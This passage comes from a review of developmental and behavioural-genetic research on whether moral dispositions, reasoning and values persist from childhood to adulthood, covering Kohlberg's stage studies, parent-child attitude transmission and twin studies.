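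The reasons people gave for helping changed a good deal over the same years. Eisenberg, Carlo and colleagues (1995), in *Prosocial Development in Late Adolescence*, analysed participants' reasoning about stories in which helping someone requires a sacrifice. Appeals to one's own pleasure or gain became less common until adolescence and then somewhat more common in early adulthood. Appeals to the other person's needs increased until middle childhood or early adolescence and then declined. In later years, early sharers generally did not reason at a higher level than others, although they continued to report more sympathy.

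Studies of toddlers suggest that differences in kindness appear early, but that one sort of kindness does not yet strongly predict another. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a long-term study, found stable differences in prosocial behaviour between eighteen months and three years. More prosocial toddlers also had fewer callous traits at seven. But in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023) tested 151 children and found that those who helped spontaneously at eighteen months were not especially likely to share. By three, helping and sharing had become partly related.

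### Obeying when nobody is watching

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, studied what she called early conscience. In one test, a parent forbids a child to touch a shelf of attractive toys, then leaves the room. The child has a dull sorting task to do, and a camera records whether he keeps away from the shelf. In another, the experimenter leaves the child unsupervised to play a throwing game for a prize, with rules that make winning almost impossible. Kochanska also measured guilt by letting children believe they had broken something precious to the experimenter, who soon reassured them.

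*Developmental Relations between Sympathy, Moral Emotion Attributions, Moral Reasoning, and Social Justice* (Daniel, Dys and colleagues, 2014) cites Nazan Aksan and Kochanska (2005), who found that early moral emotions predicted how far children later made rules their own. In a later study, Kochanska and colleagues (2010) observed 100 children at about two, three and four. Those who more reliably kept their parents' rules when alone got on better at school and with other children at six and a half, and had fewer behaviour problems, according to parents and teachers. These predictions covered two to four and a half years, a much shorter span than in Munich or Arizona.

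These tests have an advantage over interviews because a child who believes he is alone has little reason to try to impress anyone. But "don't touch those toys" is hardly a moral rule. In Turiel's terms it is a convention, like the rule against wearing pyjamas to school, because touching the toys would be fine if the parent allowed it. A child who obeys may have a conscience, or may just be good at resisting temptation.

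### Temperament as a common cause

Self-control could explain much of the continuity in all these studies. A child who can restrain himself will find it easier to give up a toy or leave a forbidden shelf alone, and twenty years later he may find it easier to stay out of trouble. In Eisenberg's group, people who had been spontaneously prosocial in preschool described themselves as less impulsive at 19 to 20 (r = −.40). In New Zealand, Avshalom Caspi (2000) found that children whom observers had classed as poorly controlled at age three reported committing more crimes at 21.

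Ratings of kindergarten children raise the same problem. According to PsyPost's *Early prosocial behavior a significant predictor of kids’ future*, a one-point drop in a child's score for social competence was associated with a 67 per cent higher chance of arrest by 25. A one-point rise was associated with twice the chance of graduating from college, and children with lower scores were more likely to need public housing. A score that predicts all this probably reflects general social skills and self-control as much as concern for others.

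In the Munich study, moral answers at 18 still predicted conduct after the researchers accounted for personality, which suggests that temperament does not explain everything. But this evidence applies only to late adolescence. Eisenberg's sample was too small to separate early sympathy from early self-control in the same way.

A stable home could also keep children in the same position relative to their peers. In her cohort, the more warmth and reasoning mothers reported using with their children, the more sympathetic friends found those children at ages 25 to 32. Inherited differences may contribute too.

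### From kindness to moral belief

Even if larger studies confirm that kind four-year-olds tend to become kind adults, this would not show that the adults kept their moral beliefs. One sympathetic woman may oppose abortion out of concern for the fetus, while another defends it out of concern for the pregnant woman, and either may have held the opposite view ten years earlier. Moral beliefs can also remain when sympathy fades. A nurse worn down by her work may feel much less for her patients than she once did but be as convinced as ever that she ought to help them.

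Weak correlations also don't show that beliefs changed. The Munich interviewers made sure that every child knew the rule in each story. If all of the children believed at five that stealing is wrong and still believed it at 23, the belief would have persisted without producing a correlation, because a correlation can only be calculated when people differ. The study therefore leaves open whether the children kept the moral judgments they shared, which matter most to anyone looking for a universal ethics.

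Further results from the Swiss project come closest to linking early feelings with a moral value. Daniel's team studied 1,273 younger children and found that those who were more sympathetic at six and nine gave more weight to social justice at twelve. The team measured this value only at twelve, so we can't tell whether it lasted. *Moral and social antecedents of young adults’ attitudes toward social inequality* (Malti, Dys and colleagues, 2017) reports repeated measurements from the older group, who were asked how important it was to treat people fairly, to treat everyone equally and to reduce inequality. Sympathy and moral emotions at 15 predicted how important participants considered these aims at 18, even among those who had given them the same ratings at 15, so feelings may help to change values as well as preserve them.

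The same analysis puts a rough limit on how well social justice values persisted from 15 to 18. All the predictors together explained 12 per cent of the differences in these values at 18. If that figure includes the contribution of the participants' values at 15, as is usual in such a calculation, the correlation between the two ages can't have been higher than about .35, the square root of .12. The scale had only three questions and was not very reliable, and correcting for this raises the limit to about .56. Even with a correlation of .56, many of these teenagers would have changed rank relative to one another within three years in how much they cared about fairness and equality.

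## Kohlberg's twenty-year study of moral reasoning

The Swiss teenagers rated how much fairness mattered to them, but two people can give the same rating for different reasons. Lawrence Kohlberg was interested in those reasons, and in the 1950s he began asking boys in Chicago why particular acts were right or wrong. He and his colleagues kept interviewing many of them for twenty years. As young men, few of them still reasoned the way they had at ten. It is much harder to tell from the interviews whether their values changed too.

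### Heinz and the drug

Kohlberg's best-known story is about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked his subjects whether Heinz should have done it.

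The interviewer then asks why, and follows up with questions such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Kohlberg did not much care whether someone answered yes or no. He sorted the reasons into stages, and people at the same stage can reach either verdict. Some of the answers in the table come from children Crain quotes, and others were invented to fit the definitions.

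| Stage | What makes an act right | Heinz should steal | Heinz should not steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | He asked first and took nothing big, so he won't get punished | It's against the law, and he'll go to jail |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | He may need his wife to look after the children | He might get more years in prison than he could stand |
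| 3 | Being a good person to those close to one | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die | His family would be ashamed of him |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society in order | He took on a duty to her when he married, though he must accept his sentence | If everyone with a good reason broke the law, there would be chaos |
| 5 | Respecting basic rights and laws that free people could agree on | Her right to live comes before anyone's property | He should press for a fairer law, because people can't rely on rights that others override when desperate |

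Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, because the child does not yet speak as a member of a group. At the two conventional stages, people take the point of view of their family or their society. At stage 5, which is postconventional, they ask what any good society would have to protect. Kohlberg also described a sixth stage, at which a person looks for a solution that everyone involved could accept without knowing whose place they would occupy. He later dropped it from the scoring manual, because he found hardly anyone who reasoned that way consistently and his dilemmas did not distinguish it well from stage 5.

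Most children at stage 1 condemn Heinz's theft. People typically defend it at stage 3, many condemn it again at stage 4, and they tend to defend it at stage 5. A boy who followed this pattern would reverse his verdict three times while growing up. Kohlberg would give the same scores to a boy who said at every interview that Heinz should not steal, provided his reasoning moved through the same stages.

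A value can also last through all these changes. Someone may care about human life at every stage, at first because the authorities protect it, later because people love one another, and eventually for its own sake. Crain gives a similar example of two cultures, one that teaches boys it is wrong to hit someone who insults them and another that teaches it is all right. At stage 1 the boys defend their rules by saying that they will or won't get punished. At stage 4 one argues that society would collapse if everyone fought, and the other that it would collapse if nobody defended his honour. Both have kept the rule they learned as children and found a better argument for it. If this is common, people could keep the morality of their upbringing for life even as their moral reasoning changes greatly.

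Kohlberg's interviews probably exaggerate how much young children's morality differs from adults'. In Turiel's interviews, described earlier, children well under ten said that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. A child who equates wrongness with punishment would not be expected to say this. The Heinz story is harder than Turiel's playground cases because it sets a life against property and the law. A young child may understand that hurting people is wrong and still fall back on reasoning about punishment when asked to settle such a conflict.

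### Twenty years of interviews

Kohlberg began with 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16, from middle- and lower-class families. His team returned to them every three or four years, until the youngest were about 30 and the oldest about 36. Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman reported the results in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They had seen 58 of the boys often enough to trace their development. They used the responses of seven to write a new scoring manual, then tested it on those of the other 51.

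Each boy answered questions about nine dilemmas. A scorer matched his reasons to examples in the manual, and about two thirds of the reasons fell at his most common stage. This consistency matters to Kohlberg's theory because he believed that a stage is a general way of thinking that a person applies to promises, theft and punishment alike. But about a third of the reasons fell at other stages, and to fit the theory, a boy who gives answers from two stages must be moving from one to the other.

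None of the 51 boys skipped a stage, and according to Crain only about 6 per cent showed signs of moving backwards. The absence of skipping is impressive given the long gaps between interviews, because a boy who passed quickly through stage 3 between the ages of 13 and 16 would have seemed to jump from stage 2 to stage 4.

Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook chart based on the same data, gives the typical ages. Reasoning at stages 1 and 2 declined sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 increased and then declined. Stage 4 increased throughout adolescence and early adulthood, but became the most common stage only when the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 appeared in the mid-twenties and remained rare.

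These group figures don't show whether the boys kept their positions relative to one another. A fixed sequence would make the group's average rise with age even if a boy's stage at ten didn't predict the highest stage he would reach.

Kohlberg thought people move to a new stage when someone challenges their view and they can't answer with the arguments they have. He denied that the stages unfold like physical growth or that parents and teachers instil them one by one. His student Moshe Blatt tested the effect of such challenges by leading weekly discussions of moral dilemmas with sixth-grade pupils, aged about eleven or twelve. After twelve weeks, more than half had moved up a full stage. Pupils in later studies usually gained a third of a stage or less, though still more than pupils in classes without such discussions.

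### The students who seemed to go backwards

An earlier analysis of the same project had found less orderly development. Kohlberg and Richard Kramer (1969) reported that 20 per cent of their middle-class participants scored lower in the second or third year of college than at the end of high school, and one had dropped from stage 5 to stage 2. Some young men who had talked about rights and principles at school now said that morality was relative and that people should do whatever suited them.

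Kohlberg at first accepted that these students had regressed, but he thought it was temporary. In his view, they were going through an identity crisis and trying out unconventional ideas, and by 25 they had returned to a mixture of stages 4 and 5. In *Moralische Bildung versus moralische Reifung*, a chapter on the dispute, the German psychologist Georg Lind objects that this explanation makes the theory nearly empty, because an identity crisis can happen at any time and a theory that allows regression during one no longer rules anything out.

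Kohlberg later decided that his scoring was at fault. The old manual had relied too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned. A schoolboy might have picked up the phrase "right to life" in church, and a student who declared all morality relative might have thought harder about morality than the schoolboy had. The new manual required much clearer evidence for the higher stages. Under the old rules, stage 4 had been dominant by age 16, about a decade earlier than under the new ones. The new scoring therefore no longer placed many of the students at a high stage before their apparent decline.

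One concern is that Kohlberg revised his scoring method until the results fit his theory. In 1976 he proposed assigning people to stages in a way that would satisfy the requirement of an orderly sequence. Lind considers this improper, because results from a method designed to produce a sequence can't be evidence that one exists. Kohlberg had written in 1973 that a single reversal to an earlier stage would refute a stage theory, unless it was clearly a measurement error.

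Testing the new manual on the 51 boys who had not helped to create it partly answers this. But the team had already seen how many of those boys appeared to regress under the old system, and had revised the definitions of the stages partly for that reason. Studies of other people provide a fairer test. Crain mentions four that followed participants over time, two of which found somewhat more regression than Kohlberg's, up to 15 per cent. That is still a small minority, but the theory rules out any regression.

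Some of the remaining falls are probably noise. Colby's team compared them with results from people interviewed twice within about a month, when nobody's reasoning should have changed much, and found that falls over three or four years were rarer than changes over a few weeks. One would expect this if people really do develop. Suppose random error alone makes the difference between two scores vary with a standard deviation of a quarter of a stage. A boy who hasn't changed will then score lower the second time in half of all cases, but a boy who has advanced by half a stage will do so in only about 2 per cent, because the error has to be large enough to cancel his progress.

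John Michael Murphy and Carol Gilligan (1980) re-examined the question using interviews with 26 people who had taken a course on moral and political choice as undergraduates. Even with Kohlberg's revised manual, they found that a substantial share appeared to regress between adolescence and adulthood. Having faced real decisions, these participants had come to doubt that one abstract principle could settle every case, and they paid more attention to circumstances and to the consequences for the people involved. Murphy and Gilligan regarded this change as progress. It counted as decline under Kohlberg's scheme because the scheme's standard was abstract principles of justice.

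The sample was only 26 people, all of whom had chosen to study moral questions, so nobody can say from it how common this development is. But both sides of the dispute agreed that some people's reasoning had changed after adolescence, and disagreed only about whether to call the change growth or decline. Kohlberg needed it to be growth because he claimed that later stages are morally better. Whether moral reasoning persists doesn't depend on that claim.

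Lind tried to find out what had changed in such students by separately measuring which arguments they accept and how consistently they rate arguments by moral quality rather than by the side supported. Kohlberg's interview combines the two. Lind's test asks people to rate arguments from each of the six stages, for and against their own opinion. He gave it to 844 German students in their first and fifth semesters. Overall, their consistency did not fall; if anything, it rose. But some students came to accept preconventional arguments more readily and postconventional ones a little less, and nearly all of these students had been among the most consistent at the start.

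Lind takes this as evidence that the regression of 1969 affected attitudes but not the ability to judge. Chance could produce much the same pattern, though, because people selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when retested. The most consistent students are those who rate the high stages far above the low ones, so on a second test their ratings of low-stage arguments would rise and their ratings of high-stage arguments would fall even if nobody had changed.

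### Reasoning after thirty

The Chicago men were still in their thirties when the study ended. For *Developmental Trajectories in Moral Reasoning across the Lifespan* (1997), Cheryl Armon and Theo Dawson re-interviewed a small group over more than a decade, with participants ranging from young children to people of retirement age. Reasoning continued to develop in adulthood, but more slowly as people got older. Among adults, a person's stage depended more on education than on age.

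The link with education has at least two possible explanations. Years of study may give people practice in weighing arguments, or people who reason well about abstract questions may stay longer in education. Lind favours the first, and predicts that people who leave education and have little occasion to practise will stagnate or even lose some of their ability, as happens with a foreign language. He points out that in most studies the older participants were also more educated, so some of the improvement that seems to come with age may come from schooling. Armon and Dawson's results fit this fairly well, though their sample was too small to separate the effects of age and schooling precisely.

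Kohlberg's team found one aspect of moral reasoning that may settle earlier. People at the same stage gave answers that differed in content, and the team distinguished two types. Type A answers rely on authority, tradition or practical convenience, while type B answers treat people as ends in themselves and rules as something that equals can agree to change. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, describe a six-year study in several cultures in which people tended to switch once, from type A to type B, and then stay there. However, some switched back, and six years is a short time to establish that an outlook lasts.

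A person's type seems to matter for how he acts. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Kohlberg had interviewed 26 students who took part in one of these experiments. None of the type A students refused to continue, compared with 18 per cent of those whose type was unclear and 86 per cent of type B, whatever their stage. With so few students in each group, these percentages could easily have been quite different. Still, they suggest that a person's stage misses something important about what he values, as one would expect from a score designed to ignore content.

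### Women and villagers

Every participant in the Chicago study was male. Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) argued that Kohlberg had described the development of one kind of morality, concerned with rights and fair rules, and had then judged women by it. Gilligan had interviewed women who were deciding whether to have an abortion, many of whom spoke of responsibility, not hurting anyone and keeping relationships intact. Such answers look like stage 3 on Kohlberg's scale. She proposed a separate path, on which a woman first thinks mainly of her own survival, then of others at her own expense, and finally of everyone's needs, including her own.

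On the whole, women don't score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, as they should if it were biased against them. Lawrence Walker (1984) pooled the studies that had used Kohlberg's measures and found very few differences between the sexes. According to Snarey and Samuelson, the standard scoring system has no significant bias against women, and women do slightly better than men on a later questionnaire based on the stages. Researchers who followed teenagers of both sexes on Israeli kibbutzim also found that the teenagers rarely moved back to an earlier stage.

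Gilligan's other point, that Kohlberg neglected care, has held up better. Kohlberg maintained that his idea of justice already included care, but Snarey and Samuelson conclude that care is a separate moral concern, that both sexes use it, and that Kohlberg's dilemmas and manual represent it poorly. Over twenty years, someone might become much more or less devoted to the people who depend on her without changing stage. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about whether people keep the sympathy that Eisenberg traced from nursery school.

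Critics also asked whether the stages describe anyone outside educated Western cities. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. He found the first four stages almost everywhere, and people seldom skipped a stage or returned to an earlier one. He found postconventional reasoning in complex societies with developed education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan, but not in traditional villages. Crain reports that adults in isolated villages and tribal communities rarely go beyond stage 3.

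Some of this evidence came from Kenya, where Edwards (1975), in *Societal complexity and moral development*, compared 52 students at the University of Nairobi with 58 people in seven communities in the Central and Western Provinces. Trained students interviewed the community members during the students' vacation. As her title suggests, Edwards related moral reasoning to the complexity of a person's society. Kohlberg gave a similar explanation. In a village where everyone knows everyone, norms of care and empathy work well and people have little reason to question them. A young person who moves to a city finds that these norms do little to govern dealings between strangers, and begins to see why people need general laws.

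This reply keeps the order of the stages but no longer treats reaching the later ones as a test of maturity. On this account, a villager who reasons at stage 3 throughout adulthood is not immature, because nothing in his surroundings has given him reason to change. His sister in Nairobi may have revised her reasoning twice more by the same age. How long people keep the moral reasoning of their youth would then depend heavily on whether they stay where they grew up.

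Snarey also suspected that scorers had missed some principled reasoning because it did not look like the examples in the manual. Members of a kibbutz, for instance, might appeal to equality and shared ownership where an American would appeal to individual rights. Snarey and Samuelson conclude that people in different cultures go through the early stages in the same order but reach different principles at the highest stages. This gives less support than Kohlberg promised to the idea that moral development leads to the same principles everywhere.

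### From stages to schemas

James Rest, who had worked with Kohlberg's ideas since the 1960s, thought the interview was part of the problem. People often can't explain how they reached a conclusion, and when they try, they may give the kind of explanation the interviewer finds natural. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, remark that the people Kohlberg interviewed sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those Gilligan interviewed sounded like feminists. Explaining a judgment from scratch is also harder than recognising a good explanation, just as recalling an old telephone number is harder than picking it out of a list.

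Rest's Defining Issues Test presents a dilemma with a list of considerations, which people rate and rank by importance. Kohlberg called the method quick and dirty, but it detects much more postconventional thinking than his interviews did. Rest's team regarded the shortage of such thinking in Kohlberg's results as one of the most serious problems with his research, since he had defined the whole sequence of stages by the highest ones and then found almost nobody who had reached them.

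The difference between the two methods also affects how much change Kohlberg really observed. If a thirteen-year-old boy can recognise a principled argument but not produce one, part of his progress over the next ten years will be learning to express what he already partly understood. In an experiment by Rest, adolescents who read arguments from several stages preferred the highest one, whether or not they fully understood it. Some may just have liked the impressive language, so Rest included lofty but meaningless statements in his test to identify people who choose statements for how they sound.

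Other researchers have checked the order of the stages with recognition tasks, which don't rely on Kohlberg's scorers. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements by moral sophistication, and their rankings matched the predicted order. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed Defining Issues Tests, also found that the data fit the predicted order well. These results make it unlikely that the order is just a product of Kohlberg's revised manual. But people can agree on which of two arguments is more sophisticated without having held the simpler one first, so only studies that follow individuals over time can show that people develop in this order.

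Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone (1983) had students complete Rest's test once as themselves and once as they thought a political radical would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher when posing as radicals, so they had evidently understood the higher-scoring answers but not chosen them as themselves. A rise in someone's score over the years may therefore partly reflect a leftward shift in her political values, even though the test is meant to measure reasoning.

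Rest and colleagues kept Kohlberg's idea that people develop from conventional to postconventional thinking, but replaced his staircase of stages with schemas, general patterns of understanding that a situation can bring to mind. Most people have several schemas and rely on some more than others, so development is a gradual shift in how often they use each. Rest and colleagues also limited the theory's scope. It works best for questions about laws and institutions, and less well for everyday matters such as loyalty to a friend or courtesy to a neighbour.

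On this view, a drop in a student's score is no longer a problem for the theory, since he may be using an earlier way of thinking more often for a while. A man of forty may also still use the reasoning of his childhood. He may argue about capital punishment from the rights of the accused and still decide where to park based on whether he will get a fine.

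## Parents and children: how much upbringing passes on

Kohlberg denied that parents instil the stages of moral reasoning, but his interviews were not designed to show whether children take over their parents' moral opinions. Suppose Anna, who is fifty, opposes the death penalty, as her mother did. Someone who says that she got this view from her mother could mean any of three things:

- Her mother's teaching shaped her view while she was growing up.
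- That teaching still explains her view, decades after she left home.
- Differences in upbringing explain why Anna opposes the death penalty while other people of her age support it.

Anna may have learned the view from her mother, dropped it at twenty and come back to it for her own reasons. Or her mother's teaching may have lasted, even though upbringing explains little of why fifty-year-olds disagree.

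Most of the research concerns political and religious attitudes. Some of these, such as views on abortion or racial segregation, are clearly moral judgments, but others, such as party loyalty, are at most related to moral values.

### The class of 1965

Researchers used to learn what parents believed by asking the children, who may remember their parents' views as closer to their own than they were. In 1965 the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi began a study in which they questioned American high school seniors and their parents separately. The parents' and children's views were less alike than earlier work had suggested, and the resemblance varied greatly by topic.

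*Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 1999) followed 636 parent-child pairs, about two fifths of the original number. The children answered again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, at about 26, 35 and 50. The team put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how much the children's answers rose with their parents'. A coefficient of .35 for school prayer means that children of the parents most in favour scored .35 higher, on average, than children of the parents most opposed. The table compares the children's answers at each age with their parents' answers from 1965.

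| Topic | Age 18 | Age 26 | Age 35 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | .56 | .31 | .33 | .23 |
| Church attendance | .41 | .26 | .32 | .20 |
| Whether the Bible is free of error | .39 | .33 | .35 | .28 |
| Prayer in public schools | .35 | .27 | .28 | .21 |
| Government action to integrate schools | .35 | .08 | .12 | .08 |
| Feelings towards white and Black people | .33 | .22 | .22 | .15 |
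| Trust in government | .18 | −.01 | .00 | .03 |
| Tolerance of nonconformists | .13 | .12 | .16 | .12 |

Much of the resemblance between children's views and their parents' disappeared between the ages of 18 and 26, and the rest faded more slowly. At 50, people's views on religion and school prayer were still somewhat related to those their parents had held 32 years earlier. On school integration, perhaps the most clearly moral issue covered, almost no resemblance remained by 26.

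The parents' views changed too. In 1982 the children's views on school integration were closer to their parents' current views (.27) than to their parents' 1965 views (.12). On school prayer, parents and children were more alike in 1982 (.44) than when they had lived together. Parents and grown children may keep influencing each other, or a shared trait such as social class or party loyalty may lead them to react to events in the same way. In either case, people can agree with their parents all their lives without keeping the views they learned as children.

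Children tended to pick up their parents' views on concrete, emotionally charged topics that came up often, such as political parties, religion and race. They were less likely to pick up abstract attitudes such as tolerance. Measurement error hid some of the resemblance between parents and children, especially on race. When Jennings and colleagues corrected for it, racial attitudes passed on almost as strongly as party loyalty and religion.

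Jennings's team found that the most politically involved parents passed on some moral views more strongly than the least involved parents did, and others less strongly. The team measured involvement by the parents' political activity and by how often the family talked about politics. On whether the Bible is free of error, the estimated coefficient between parents' and children's views was .55 for the most involved families and .20 for the least. On school prayer it was about the same for both. On school integration it was .24 for the most involved families and .52 for the least. Students in 1965 were more likely than their parents to support integration, and this gap was most common in politically active homes. The team's explanation is that such homes also expose children to the political movements of the day, in this case the civil rights movement.

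For school prayer and tolerance, the steadiness of the parents' own views mattered more. The coefficient for school prayer was .59 where the parent's answers changed least between 1965 and 1982, and −.09 where they changed most. Children presumably find it easier to learn a view that a parent expresses consistently. But measurement error may account for part of the difference, because a parent who answers surveys carelessly will seem to change her mind, and her answers will also be a poor guide to what she taught. Clinton Jenkins later analysed the same data and, according to ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation*, found that parents with consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions were also more likely to pass them on.

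Students who agreed with their parents at 18 changed their views less over the next eight years than students who disagreed. On school prayer, the coefficient linking students' answers at 18 and 26 was .49 for those who had agreed with their parents and .10 for those who had disagreed. After 26, the two groups' views were about equally stable. Jennings and colleagues conclude that views learned at home help young adults resist new influences. Continued contact with parents could produce the same pattern by reinforcing the views of children who agreed with them and encouraging those who disagreed to change theirs.

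In 1997 the former students' own children filled in questionnaires. Those in their late teens were about as similar to their parents on party loyalty and school prayer as the class of 1965 had been to theirs, and more similar on religion. The earlier results therefore weren't limited to people who grew up in the 1960s. The parent-child coefficient for school integration, by then a much less prominent issue, had dropped to .11.

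### A mother's beliefs and her child's politics

When a parent and a teenager agree, the teenager may have persuaded the parent. *Developmental Antecedents of Political Ideology* (Fraley, Griffin and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by using a study that began with newborns. When the babies were a month old, their mothers rated statements such as "Children should always obey their parents." At about 18, 708 of the children gave their opinions on 28 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and racial segregation.

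Mothers with more authoritarian attitudes tended to have children who were more conservative at 18, with a correlation of .21. If scores follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of the children whose mothers were in the more authoritarian half would be in the more conservative half. Differences in family income and education explained only a little of the link. The researchers had also filmed the mothers helping their children with difficult tasks. Mothers who helped more sensitively had slightly less conservative children, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the mothers' attitudes.

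Wegemer and Vandell (2020), in *Parenting, Temperament, and Attachment Security as Antecedents of Political Orientation*, studied the same group again at age 26 and found a link of about the same strength. Birthplace predicted people's politics at least as well. The correlation with conservatism was .19 for a mother's authoritarian beliefs and .23 for being born in one rural part of North Carolina.

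A mother who believed in obedience when her child was born probably believed in it for the next seventeen years, so these results do not mean that the first month of life is decisive. Parents' values also are not reflected in everything their children do. *Children's inequality aversion in intergroup contexts* reports that neither mothers' nor fathers' scores on the moral foundations predicted how much their children disliked unequal divisions.

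A mother also passes on half her genes. If genes accounted for two fifths of the differences between people in an attitude, they alone would produce a correlation of about .20 between parent and child, which is close to the correlation Fraley and colleagues observed.

### What twins can show

To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, behaviour geneticists compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half on average. Both kinds usually grow up with the same parents and the same moral instruction, so if identical twins have more similar views than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

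The calculation divides the differences between people into three shares. The genetic share is the part due to inherited differences. The shared-environment share covers everything else that makes twins alike, such as their parents' teaching, their school and their neighbourhood. The individual-environment share covers whatever else makes twins differ, including separate friends, accidents and random error in their answers.

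Suppose the correlation on some question is .60 for identical twins and .40 for fraternal twins. The identical twins' correlation contains the whole genetic share plus the shared-environment share, while the fraternal twins' contains half the genetic share plus the same shared-environment share. The difference of .20 is therefore half the genetic share. *ACE in the Hole*, a methodological paper on twin studies in political science, gives the formulas:

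$$\text{genetic share} = 2 \times (.60 - .40) = .40$$

$$\text{shared environment} = 2 \times .40 - .60 = .20$$

$$\text{individual environment} = 1 - .60 = .40$$

A genetic share of .40 means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in opinion within the group, not that 40 per cent of any one person's opinion comes from her genes. Genes may affect opinions very indirectly, for example by making some people more fearful or more curious than others.

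Random measurement error makes both genes and families look less important than they are. If the question in the example had a reliability of .70, error would account for .30 of the total variance, all of it counted in the individual-environment share. Correcting for it would raise the genetic share to about .57 and the shared-environment share to about .29.

The formulas also assume that couples are no more alike genetically than strangers. People often marry partners who share their views, and if those views are partly heritable, fraternal twins will have more than half of the relevant genes in common. If they had 60 per cent in common, the genetic share in the example would be .50 and the shared-environment share only .10.

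Critics have mostly attacked another assumption, called equal environments, which holds that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in the respects that matter for the attitude. They object that people treat identical twins more alike, and that identical twins spend more time together and have more friends in common. If this raised the identical twins' correlation by .10 in the example, the true genetic share would be .20, half the calculated figure, and the shared-environment share would be .30.

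Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested with new data whether environmental explanations of this kind could alone account for twins' ideological similarity, and found little support for them. Defenders of the method can add that people may treat identical twins alike because the twins already behave alike, in which case the similar treatment would be partly an effect of genes. These replies make it hard to argue that genes have no influence on political attitudes, but they don't show that the usual estimates of that influence are accurate. Even a modest effect of similar treatment would make the estimates much too high.

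In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) studied a large sample of American twins and found that genes play an important part in political attitudes but a more modest one in party loyalty. This fits the 1965 panel, in which party loyalty was among the things students most often shared with their parents.

### After leaving home

*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined repeated surveys of young twins with surveys of adult twins. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before early adulthood. The environment the twins shared, including their parents' teaching, became much more influential between the ages of nine and 17. Genes had a sizeable influence among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and that influence stayed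 about the same for the rest of adult life.

This fits behaviour geneticists' expectation that inherited differences emerge more strongly once people choose their own surroundings. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* also describes this process. For example, a cautious young man from a radical family may find cautious friends and become more conservative, and his identical twin may do the same in another city.

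If this is right, parents can strongly influence a 17-year-old and have lost most of that influence by the time she is 25. Wegemer and Vandell found that mothers' beliefs predicted their children's politics about equally well at 18 and at 26, but on this account the link may come mainly from upbringing at 18 and partly from genes at 26.

Other twin studies show a different pattern. PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently* describes a study of authoritarianism and a preference for dominance in twins aged 15, 21 and 27. Genetic influence was about equally strong at each age, but the environment that twins share had almost no influence at 15 and a considerable one at 21 and 27. The researchers suspect that twins discuss politics more once they are old enough to vote. Like Hatemi's team, they compared different people at different ages, so differences between generations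 may have affected either result.

PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study that avoided this problem by surveying the same 2,471 pairs of twins, aged about 20 to 39 at the start, in 2009, 2012 and 2019. The shared environment was the main reason their views on social issues changed. This can't simply be credited to parents, because adult twins also influence each other and live through the same events.

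Adoption studies offer a more direct test because parents and adopted children are not genetically related. Genes therefore cannot explain a resemblance between them, unless agencies placed the children with families similar to their birth families. Abrahamson and colleagues (2002) found that parents passed on conservatism and religiousness to children aged 12 to 15 by non-genetic means. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, both parents had influenced their children through genes and by other means. The genetic influence was largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the influence of the home was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

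The result for egalitarianism is especially relevant because equality is a moral value as well as a political preference. Most people over thirty have lived away from their parents for years, and the study did not need the equal-environments assumption, so it is the strongest evidence that parents' influence lasts after children leave home. However, it cannot show when that influence took place, which could have been in childhood or as late as the year before the survey.

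### Moral foundations and dilemmas

Twin researchers have also studied moral concerns directly, but they first had to settle whether their questionnaires were good enough. Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2016) found little evidence that genes influence people's scores on the moral foundations. Jonathan Haidt objected on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that the very short questionnaire they had improvised for their first survey was too poor to support that conclusion.

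A poor questionnaire can hide genetic influence. The original loyalty scale had a reliability of only .24, so it could not show a genetic share above .24 even if genes caused every true difference in loyalty. A reanalysis deliberately designed to favour genes estimated their share at .12 to .14 with a ten-question version and .23 to .24 with a twenty-question version. If the longer version simply contained less error, the estimate would be expected to rise like this, but models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

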